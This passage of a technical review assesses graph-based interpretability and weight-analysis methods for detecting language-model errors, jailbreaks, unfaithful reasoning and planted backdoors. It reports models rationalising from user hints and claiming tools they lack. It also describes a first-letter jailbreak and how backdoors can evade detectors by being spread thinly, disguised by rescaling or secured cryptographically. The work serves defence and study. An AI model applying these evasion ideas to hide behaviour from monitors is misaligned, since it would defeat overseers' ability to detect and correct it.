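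### How much comes from the shape of the graph

Zhao and colleagues call their list of numbers a "structural fingerprint", but much of it has little to do with structure. They divide the numbers into three groups:

- Global statistics are the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the top output token and the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread).
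- Node statistics describe how active and influential the nodes are, how much influence comes from error nodes, and how many features are active in each layer.
- Topological statistics include the number of edges, their weights, the density, the most central nodes, the number of separate pieces and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

To see what each group contributes, they removed one at a time on the arithmetic task:

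| Information given to the classifier | AUROC × 100 | Correct steps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| No topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.19% |
| No global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| No node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |

Removing the topology lowers the score by 1.58 points, less than removing either of the other groups does. Switching from decision trees to logistic regression lowers the full score by more, to 89.5.

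The wiring may contribute more than 1.58 points, because the groups overlap and a classifier that loses the topology can recover some of it from the other groups. Influence scores, for example, add up effects along paths through the graph. Giving a classifier only the topology would show how much it can do with shape alone, and shuffling the edges would show whether it matters which nodes are connected. The reported experiments include neither test.

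Output confidence can't explain the result either, since the top token's probability alone scored 61.87 on arithmetic and entropy scored 60.03. Most of the signal probably comes from how strongly features activate, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in.

When the researchers plotted the summaries in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Some correct steps lay in a region with no wrong steps. A graph can therefore sometimes be good evidence that a step is correct, but a graph typical of wrong steps is often typical of correct steps too, which fits the large number of false alarms.

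In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to code written by Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, with one graph per line. They report that graph statistics predicted whether a line was correct better than the baselines did, in Python, Java and C++. Individual statistics differed only moderately between correct and incorrect lines. The number of active features, for instance, differed by about half a standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the feature count alone would score about 64. GPT-4o, another language model, labelled the lines, so the classifier may partly have learned GPT-4o's judgement.

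### Moving to a different task

A classifier trained on one task often fails on another. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of their three tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on school maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| School maths | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
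| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat a baseline that needs no training. Even that lead is uncertain, because the Boolean test set contains only about 50 wrong steps and its scores could be off by several points. The arithmetic classifier did only slightly better than guessing on school maths, even though both tasks involve adding and multiplying small numbers.

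Training on all three tasks at once restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn the error patterns of all three. But anyone monitoring a model this way would still need labelled errors from every kind of task it performs.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared 57 failures by Qwen3 models on benchmarks for following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs. No single structural measure sorted the failures into separate clusters. This is consistent with the high scores within one task, because the study didn't compare failures with successes, and a combination of measures can separate runs that no single measure separates. But it is evidence against each type of failure having an easily recognisable graph shape.

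### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems look up documents and give them to a language model along with the question. The model can still answer wrongly when the right evidence is in front of it. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* compared graphs of correct and wrong answers by Llama-3 8B Instruct on three datasets of questions that require several pieces of evidence. For each dataset, the researchers took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, as judged by another language model. They combined the features at each token position, so that the graphs show influence between tokens, and calculated six statistics:

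| Statistic | In graphs of correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Longest directed path | longer |
| Average number of edges per node | higher |
| Density | higher |
| Share of three-node sets with no edges | lower |
| Share of three-node sets in which two nodes point to the third | higher |
| Highest PageRank (how much influence collects in one node) | lower |

The researchers interpret this as deeper and better integrated reasoning, and they report a similar pattern in Qwen-3 8B. The six statistics don't amount to six independent pieces of evidence, though. For a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges,

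$$\text{average degree} = \frac{2|E|}{|V|}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

so the average degree is always $2(|V|-1)$ times the density. Among graphs of equal size, these are the same measurement. A denser graph will also usually have fewer three-node sets without edges.

Text length may explain part of the difference. The nodes correspond to tokens, so a longer written answer adds nodes and allows longer paths. The researchers balanced the numbers of correct and wrong answers but do not describe matching them for length.

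Length can be a strong clue to correctness. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) drew graphs of models' written reasoning, with steps as nodes and dependencies as edges. On graduate-level science questions, a message-passing network given only these graphs predicted whether the final answer was right with 64.8–70.5% accuracy, depending on the model. A simple baseline that used length reached 57.6–65.9%, so structure added 3.4 to 7.8 points.

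For the documents task, the researchers trained a graph transformer, which combines message passing with attention between all the nodes. Its inputs included a role label for each token as well as the six statistics. For each dataset, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and the other 500 for testing. Averaged over the three datasets, the classifier improved accuracy by 11.53% over its only baseline.

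For that baseline, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They didn't train the baseline or adjust its threshold. If the model favours "Yes", as it may well do when judging its own answer, the baseline will score close to 50% on a balanced test set even if the "Yes" probabilities rank the answers well. Fitting a threshold on the training examples would make the comparison fairer, and comparing against a probe on the activations would be a harder test still.

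### Jailbreaks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used graphs to study jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests. They attempted 30 jailbreaks and paired each with a harmless prompt. Four of the jailbreak attempts succeeded.

The researchers drew a graph for each prompt and matched nodes between the two graphs of a pair when their activations were similar enough. The overall difference between the graphs is the share of nodes without a match:

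$$\Delta_G = 1 - \frac{2\,|V_{\text{matched}}|}{|V_{\text{harmless}}| + |V_{\text{attack}}|}$$

Another measure follows the 20 strongest paths of the harmless graph. The strength $A(p)$ of a path $p$ is the product of its edge weights, and the change in it is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{harmless}}(p)|}{A_{\text{harmless}}(p) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a path has edges of 0.5 and 0.4, its strength is 0.2. If the second edge falls to 0.1 under the attack, the strength falls to 0.05 and $R$ is 0.75. The researchers averaged $R$ over the paths. They also counted the features that the attack weakened and the features that appeared only under attack.

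| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall difference | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Weakened features | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.23 to −0.003 |
| New features | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.07 to 0.61 |
| Change along shared paths | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.19 to 0.72 |

Three of the four intervals exclude zero, including two whose p-values are far from significant. But Wagle and colleagues say that only the path measure's interval does, and they conclude that only this measure predicts success. With only four successes, none of the intervals is very reliable.

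The path measure worked best on eleven attempts from one family of attacks. All four successes were in this family and scored at least 0.88, while its seven failures scored at most 0.67. If the scores were unrelated to success, the chance of the successes taking the top four places would be 1 in 330. However, the researchers picked out the family after the main analysis and added one of the successes to it by hand. The threshold of 0.8 they propose for this family also can't hold in general, because the mean and spread they report for all 30 attempts (0.641 and 0.457) are possible only if some failures from other families scored above 0.8.

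They call the measure "path rerouting" and suggest that successful attacks send the computation along other routes, but the scores don't quite fit that description. A path that vanishes scores 1, and three of the four successful attacks averaged more than 1, so some of the harmless prompt's own paths must have more than doubled in strength or changed sign.

The researchers then tried 500 further pairs, in which the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated subjects. The overall difference averaged 0.964, which means only about 4% of nodes had a match. With so few matches, the graphs had no paths in common, and the path measure was exactly zero for all 500 pairs.

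This failure is dangerous because a pair whose paths didn't change at all also scores zero. A monitor that treats high scores as suspicious would have passed every prompt, including the 42 of 500 attacks that succeeded. A safer program would report that it could not make a comparison.

Another weakness is that the graphs include at most the model's first ten layers, so they would omit a defence that acts in later layers. In a separate analysis of activations, Wagle and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests separated more clearly at layer 15.

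### Calculating and working backwards

The studies described so far mostly compare graphs by their statistics. Lindsey and colleagues instead read a few graphs by hand. They compared the graph for a sum in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards with the graph for an honest calculation.

In the honest case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and its graph shows it taking the square root of 64. In the other case, it had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. Its graph shows it dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. Reduced to their main steps, the two graphs look like this:

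| Part of the graph | Honest calculation | Working backwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First input | 64, from the question | 4, from the user's hint |
| Second input | square root | 5, the next multiplier |
| Intermediate node | √64 = 8 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| Output | 8 | 8, as the digit in 0.8 |

Without their labels, both are the same graph, with two nodes feeding a third that feeds a fourth. Colour refinement, motif counts, eigenvalues, density and path length give identical results. The full graphs contain many more nodes, and their summaries would almost certainly differ, but so would the summaries of two genuine calculations on different questions.

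Naming every feature would separate the two graphs, but it would also separate two graphs in which the model works backwards from different hints. Labels for the source of each token, such as the question, the hint or the model's own earlier text, are better suited to this task. They are similar to the role labels in the study of retrieved documents.

Even then, counting the hint nodes isn't enough, because an honest run can include a hint that the model ignores. A more direct summary is the share of influence on the output $y$ that comes from the hint:

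$$H = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{hint}} B_{i \to y}}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{all tokens}} B_{i \to y}}$$

where $B_{i \to y}$ is the total influence of token $i$ along all paths, as in pruning. In the simplified graphs, if both inputs contribute equally and the 5 comes from outside the hint, $H$ is ½ for working backwards and 0 for the honest calculation. This needs no graph kernel, only labels for the tokens and a sum over paths. It still wouldn't explain why the model used the hint, since the attention that brought it in is outside the graph.

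Lindsey and colleagues also describe a third case, in which the model had no hint and claimed to use a calculator it doesn't have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. An unlabelled summary is more likely to detect this case, because a missing calculation could leave a thinner or shallower graph. Working backwards is harder to detect from shape because the model carries out a sound calculation on the wrong input.

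Banfi and colleagues found a similar contrast in written reasoning. Their network, which was not given the text, correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of hallucinated ones. Redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, but a false statement can occupy the same place in an argument as a true one.

Lindsey and colleagues asked whether signatures of unfaithful reasoning generalise across prompts well enough for an automatic classifier. Their examples can't answer this, because they chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the residual stream, without using graphs, and found that the probes could identify reasoning that rationalises a hinted answer, even when the written steps didn't reveal it. This held in several model families and datasets. A graph classifier would have to outperform such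 a probe to justify the effort it requires.

### From prediction to cause

A graph statistic can help detect a failure even if what it measures plays no part in causing it. But a correlation without a causal explanation may disappear when the task changes, and it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. Most of these studies therefore also tried to change the model's behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues corrected two of a model's arithmetic errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other, the model misread a minus sign, and they corrected the error by strengthening a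 multiplication feature.

These are two chosen examples, and weakening a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication in correct steps too. The examples support the claim that one feature caused one error. They don't show that density or path length had any effect, because the researchers changed the activation of a named feature.

In the intervention for retrieved documents, the researchers strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the retrieved text in early layers, then strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their view that wrong answers rely too little on the question. They formed that view from graphs whose tokens had role labels, and could not have reached it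 from the six shape statistics alone.

For the four successful jailbreaks, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that each attack had activated most strongly, but the model didn't return to refusing in any of them. They suggest that an attack's effect is spread over many features, so removing three isn't enough. That can't be the full explanation, because one of the four graphs had only three new features, and removing all of them made no difference. The cause in that case may lie in later layers, in attention or in features that were already active.

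The interventions by Lindsey and colleagues give the best causal evidence, because the graphs predicted what would happen on altered prompts. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the written reasoning, which then led to the new suggestion. On the square root problem, the model still found 8 whatever hint it was given.

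The researchers also restored a refusal in the jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" from first letters. They compared the jailbreak's graph with that of an ordinary refusal and hypothesised that the model had recognised the word but had not connected it with a request for instructions. Switching on a bomb-making feature at that word, at ten times its later activation, could make the model refuse immediately, whereas general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. The researchers could choose the right feature because they knew what each one represented, which they would not have learned from an unlabelled comparison of the same two graphs.

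## Whether a dangerous difference could stay invisible

Researchers who compare graphs of good and bad runs already know which runs went wrong. If nobody has triggered a hidden behaviour, there is no bad run to graph. To find the behaviour by comparing graphs, researchers must spot a difference between the model and a safe one without knowing where to look.

The argument that they could miss it has four premises:

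1. A harmful behaviour may depend on inputs that nobody examined, and prompt-level graphs record only the prompts that somebody did examine.
2. Two different graphs may receive the same summary.
3. Two summaries may differ by less than the noise.
4. Somebody may have hidden the difference on purpose.

Each premise describes an independent way to miss a difference, so a method that deals with three of them can still fail because of the remaining one.

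### Behaviour on inputs nobody examined

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it would not show the toy network's silent third neuron on any of the four tests. Comparing graphs of tested prompts can therefore miss much the same differences as testing outputs. Barez and colleagues consider this gap serious because standard behavioural measures, such as having testers try to provoke bad outputs, are not robust to a model that deceives its evaluators.

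Weight graphs contain every weight regardless of which inputs anyone tries, so they seem to avoid the problem. Dayan and colleagues proved that this works in theory for plain layered networks. But somebody still has to train a suitable metanetwork, so success in practice depends on how well existing detectors work.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. Teams trained detectors on clean and backdoored models, and evaluators tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters, and trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour.

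Some backdoors leave detectable traces in the weights. If a trigger has to make the network assign every kind of image to one class, the final layer must map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. The weights leading to that class then often have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect.

Another TrojAI detector selected the most informative weights and fitted a logistic regression to them. Its AUROC was at least 0.89 in five of the six rounds that Reese and colleagues list. In the other round, on object detection, it scored 0.52, while another method reached 0.93. The detector had scored 0.96 in an earlier object-detection round, so a high score on one set of models did not guarantee a high score on the next. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

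The clearest results come from LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adjust a language model without changing its original weights. An adapter stores each adjustment as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics of this product for each of four weight matrices in one attention layer, including the overall size of the adjustment and how strongly it concentrates on a single direction. A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters in each of three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of the size of the adjustments to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

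Adapters are an easy case because an adapter is already the difference between two models, so the detector doesn't have to find a small change among billions of other weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", in the training and test adapters, so the perfect score doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind of attack.

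For complete models, the best test of graph methods is in the 2026 work on hierarchical metanetworks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored image classifiers for each of three attacks, which stamp a patch on the picture (BadNets), blend a second image into it (Blended) or warp it slightly (WaNet). Each classifier had about 11 million parameters. The table shows how well different methods separated backdoored from clean models, measured by AUROC:

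| Attack | Simple statistics of each layer | Message passing on the weight graph | Best hierarchical version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.986 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Blended | 0.999 | 0.454 | 0.999 |
| WaNet | 0.997 | 0.553 | 1.000 |

Message passing on the full weight graph has the strongest theoretical guarantees of the three, but it scored at or only slightly above chance on two attacks. Lists of layer statistics, which discard the wiring inside each layer, scored almost perfectly. Training was probably the problem. The message-passing network scored 0.959 when trained to recognise all three attacks at once, so it could represent the differences but had failed to learn them from one attack at a time.

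Memory is another obstacle, because the theoretical guarantee needs at least one round of message passing per layer. A vision transformer with about 21 million parameters has a weight graph with 19.8 million edges, and some pairs of its nodes are 27 steps apart. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could run only one round on this graph with a 64 GB graphics processor. The hierarchical version needs only one round at that level of detail.

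Weight-reading networks for transformer language models are newer, and the models they read are still tiny. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, trained 4,000 language models of 3–5 million parameters on Shakespeare and then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. Their best metanetwork identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy, without seeing the originals. Another version identified which individual weights the fine-tuning had changed, with 95% accuracy. On even smaller models, the best metanetwork estimated what proportions of three text collections each model had learned from, with an average error of about 12 percentage points.

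Wolanowsky and colleagues describe these tasks as small-scale stand-ins for auditing real models. Fine-tuning is usually harmless, so an auditor would also need to know what the model had learned from it. None of the three tasks involves a planted behaviour.

One way to reach larger models would be to train a detector on small networks, which are easy to produce in large numbers. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer from small to larger networks, using networks that draw pictures and image classifiers. Their best design performed almost as well on networks up to 42 times wider than the ones it had trained on when the wide networks' training settings followed a particular scaling rule. It performed much worse under ordinary settings, and an auditor who receives a model from a stranger can't choose its training settings. Ma and colleagues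 did not test backdoor detection, and they left transfer to deeper networks for later work.

The argument for using weight graphs is partly right, because weights carry traces of some planted behaviours that no test has triggered. Detectors can find familiar kinds of backdoor in small models and adapters, but there is no comparable evidence yet for graph-based detectors on complete language models with billions of parameters.

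### Different graphs with the same summary

Exact coincidences between the graphs of two trained networks probably matter little when the graphs keep the raw weights, which are almost never exactly equal. Coincidences reappear when researchers round weights, drop names or prune edges to make graphs comparable. For example, rounding biases to 8 bits took nearly all of Dayan and colleagues' small networks out of general position. Reese and colleagues also warn that pruning or quantising a model can imitate or obscure the signs of a backdoor.

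A short summary merges different models even without any rounding. The 20 numbers that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use for an adapter stand in for hundreds of thousands of weights. Take two small adjustments to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$\Delta W_2$ is $\Delta W_1$ with its rows swapped. Swapping rows changes neither the singular values nor the collection of entries, so all five statistics are the same for both. But $\Delta W_1$ sends the first input mainly to the first output, and $\Delta W_2$ sends it mainly to the second. If the first output promotes refusal and the second promotes compliance, the two adjustments have opposite effects. The 20 numbers don't show what an adjustment does, though they may still be good at recognising backdoors,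 which often have a concentrated, repetitive structure.

A dangerous difference can also stay invisible in a much richer graph if its tokens are unnamed. Wolanowsky and colleagues represent each token in the model's vocabulary as an unnamed node. Suppose someone swaps the weights for "allow" and "deny" wherever the model reads or writes tokens. On any prompt that contains neither word, the new model answers "deny" where the old one answered "allow", and the two graphs are isomorphic. Unnamed tokens make sense for estimating what a model learned from, but they would be a poor choice for checking an access-control system.

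Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, one of their two graph constructions keeps all the information in the weights, apart from differences due to such relabelling and a few other changes that preserve the function. They add that the theorem applies only to the graph, and the message-passing network that reads it may still fail to distinguish two different graphs.

### Differences smaller than the noise

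A small circuit can greatly affect behaviour while barely changing a similarity score. In the graph of 1,000 nodes, a circuit that overrides a refusal left the WL score at 0.993. Learned summaries can have the same weakness. One design by Ma and colleagues averages over neurons so that it works on networks of any width. They prove that its output changes little when the weights change little on average, and that networks with weights this close may still compute very different functions.

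For example, take a network with one input $x$, one output and 10,000 hidden ReLU neurons, one of which is idle because all its weights are zero. Give that neuron an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. It now adds $100x \times 0.01 = x$ to the output for every positive $x$. By the averaged measure, the network has changed by only

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} + 0.01 = 0.02$$

Ma and colleagues' other design multiplies its internal vectors by the weight matrices instead of processing the weights one by one. It responds to a different measure of distance, based on how much each matrix can stretch a vector. The same change has size 2 by that measure, so a difference can stand out if the summary is well chosen.

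More data helps too, up to a point. Suppose a hidden circuit lowers the similarity to a trusted reference by $\Delta$, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. The difference in units of noise is then about

$$z = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2 / n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation between prompts and $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the variation between healthy models. Extra prompts shrink only the second term. If $\Delta$ is 0.007 and healthy models vary by 0.02, $z$ can't exceed 0.35 however many prompts the researcher uses. With bell-shaped noise, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. A closer reference, such as the same model before its last update, is worth more here than another thousand prompts.

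Even a detector that separates the two groups well can produce mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of models that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful models that the detector catches and $f$ the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged model is really harmful is

$$P = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take a public repository with 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are backdoored, and a detector that catches all 10:

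| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flagged adapters that are backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.8% | 579 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

The first row shows how little a small test can establish. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters in each family, but a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. Those adapters would also have to be as varied as the ones in the repository, because TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to details such as learning rate and length of training.

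A second check can remove many false alarms. Reese and colleagues suggest screening by weight analysis first and then running trigger inversion on the adapters it flags. If trigger inversion wrongly confirms 5% of clean adapters, independently of the first check, the 579 false alarms fall to 29, and about a quarter of the adapters still flagged are backdoored.

The two checks may not be independent, though. TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Both checks may flag a clean model with such a shortcut, because it has an input pattern that makes it fail. A court investigating sabotage would consider this a false alarm, but an engineer who wants a reliable model would probably want to know about the shortcut.

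### Hiding a difference on purpose

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker could make a malicious adjustment harder to detect by spreading it more thinly over the weights, but that this would also make it less effective. They did not test this, because they assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector.

A less reliable backdoor is good enough for many attackers, because a trigger that works one time in five has about a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Such backdoors can also be harder to find. In one TrojAI round on language models, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. In a later test on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' scores varied a lot, and the worst was close to guessing. That sample is small, and in a round on question-answering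 models the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, so less reliable triggers don't defeat every detector.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that attackers may use a published detector to design attacks that evade it. Reese and colleagues expect attackers to spread backdoors over several layers or add noise that looks harmless. Some disguises, such as rescaling ReLU neurons, change the weights without changing the network's output, so detectors that rely on weight size should normalise each neuron first.

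Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient test. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the threats that future defences must address.

### Which remedies help with which problem

**Keeping node identity** mainly stops different graphs from receiving the same summary. It also helps with noise, because a program can list the nodes that changed. But the node names must mean the same thing in both models. The TrojAI results show that weight positions are useful names when models started from the same weights and mostly noise otherwise. For image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting the weights by size, which discards their positions, raised a detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. In a round where models typically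 started from shared pre-trained weights, sorting lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

If the ancestor is available, the detector can subtract it. This raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one TrojAI round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in another. Subtraction is probably the most useful step for a company that checks successive versions of its own model, because the company has all the earlier versions.

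**Higher-order summaries** also address merging, but they do nothing about unexamined inputs, and their extra detail gives noise more places to appear. In one promising use, a TrojAI team drew graphs of which neurons in image classifiers fire together, and in backdoored models they found loops that included shortcuts between early and late layers. Colour refinement can't count loops in general. However, the method used triggered inputs, and someone who has the trigger can run the model and see what it does. Higher-order summaries also take a lot of computation, since the weight graph of the vision transformer mentioned above has about 47,000 nodes and so 2.2 billion ordered pairs. Its exact weights probably let colour refinement tell most of its neurons apart anyway, so the extra power would rarely be needed there.

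**Comparing responses to interventions** helps with more of the problems. It can separate circuits whose graphs have the same summary, as patching did for circuits A and B when they computed the same function. It can also reduce false alarms. Ex-Ray, a tool described by Reese and colleagues, starts from a suspicious trigger that makes a model classify pictures of one class as another. It finds the neurons responsible for that change, then swaps activations between ordinary pictures of the two classes to find the neurons that normally distinguish them. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger is probably a natural feature of the second class, such as stripes that make a horse look like a zebra. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2–41%.

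Responses on ordinary inputs can contain traces of behaviour that nobody has triggered. For instance, some backdoored game-playing agents showed no aversion to walking into lava even when no trigger was present. A TrojAI detector for such agents measured how small changes in ordinary observations affected an agent's choices. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one game and 0.98 on a randomised version, without adjustment.

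In the toy network, the silent neuron $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ has an outgoing weight of 100. The input (1, 1) puts it exactly at its threshold, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds an extra 1 to the output and exposes the neuron. If the bias were −3 instead of −2, small changes to the four test inputs would not activate it. A researcher could still set the neuron's activation to 1 by hand, which adds 100 to the output whatever the bias. This finds the neuron without having to find an input that triggers it, but it also produces false alarms, because some activations set by hand never occur on any real input.

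**Testing on pairs with a known hidden difference** measures how often a method misses a difference and how often it raises a false alarm. Nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing these rates, though measuring them doesn't make differences easier to see. Ideally, both models in a pair would start from the same weights and receive the same amount of extra training, but only one would have a backdoor. If the clean model had no extra training, a detector could succeed by recognising fine-tuning, as Wolanowsky and colleagues' metanetworks do. The evaluators should also keep some attacks and model designs out of the training examples, because TrojAI detectors easily overfitted to the features of one round.

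None of these remedies can rule out deliberate hiding, since they all examine the finished model. Controlling how the model is made helps more. Reese and colleagues recommend choosing training data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs and monitoring the model during use, all in combination. A company that keeps a full record of its own training can use it to rule out tampering, which a user who downloads an anonymous model can't do.

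### Questions a graph summary can and cannot reach

| Safety question | Can a graph summary answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Has anyone changed the weights since the evaluation? | Yes, though comparing the weights directly is simpler |
| Which components did an update change? | Yes, with weight graphs whose nodes have reliable names |
| Does this adapter resemble known backdoors? | Yes, as a first screen with a measured false-alarm rate |
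| Did the user's hint influence this answer? | Partly, with labels for the tokens, though the graph won't show why attention moved to the hint |
| Would the model refuse the same request in other words? | Not from the graph of one prompt |
| Does any input set off a harmful behaviour? | No, not for language models of practical size |
| Has a skilled attacker hidden something in the model? | No |

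The question about other wordings would come up constantly for a monitoring system. Making a graph for each new wording could help if the program can still match the nodes in that graph to those of a reference. That matching mostly failed when Wagle and colleagues compared prompts on unrelated subjects.

Determining whether any input could reveal a dangerous difference is harder. An exact method that worked for every network would also solve the satisfiability problem, so better graphs alone won't settle the question. A company can test something narrower, such as whether the model refuses each of 500 listed requests in ten wordings. That takes 5,000 runs of the model and no graphs, but the results don't cover requests outside the list.
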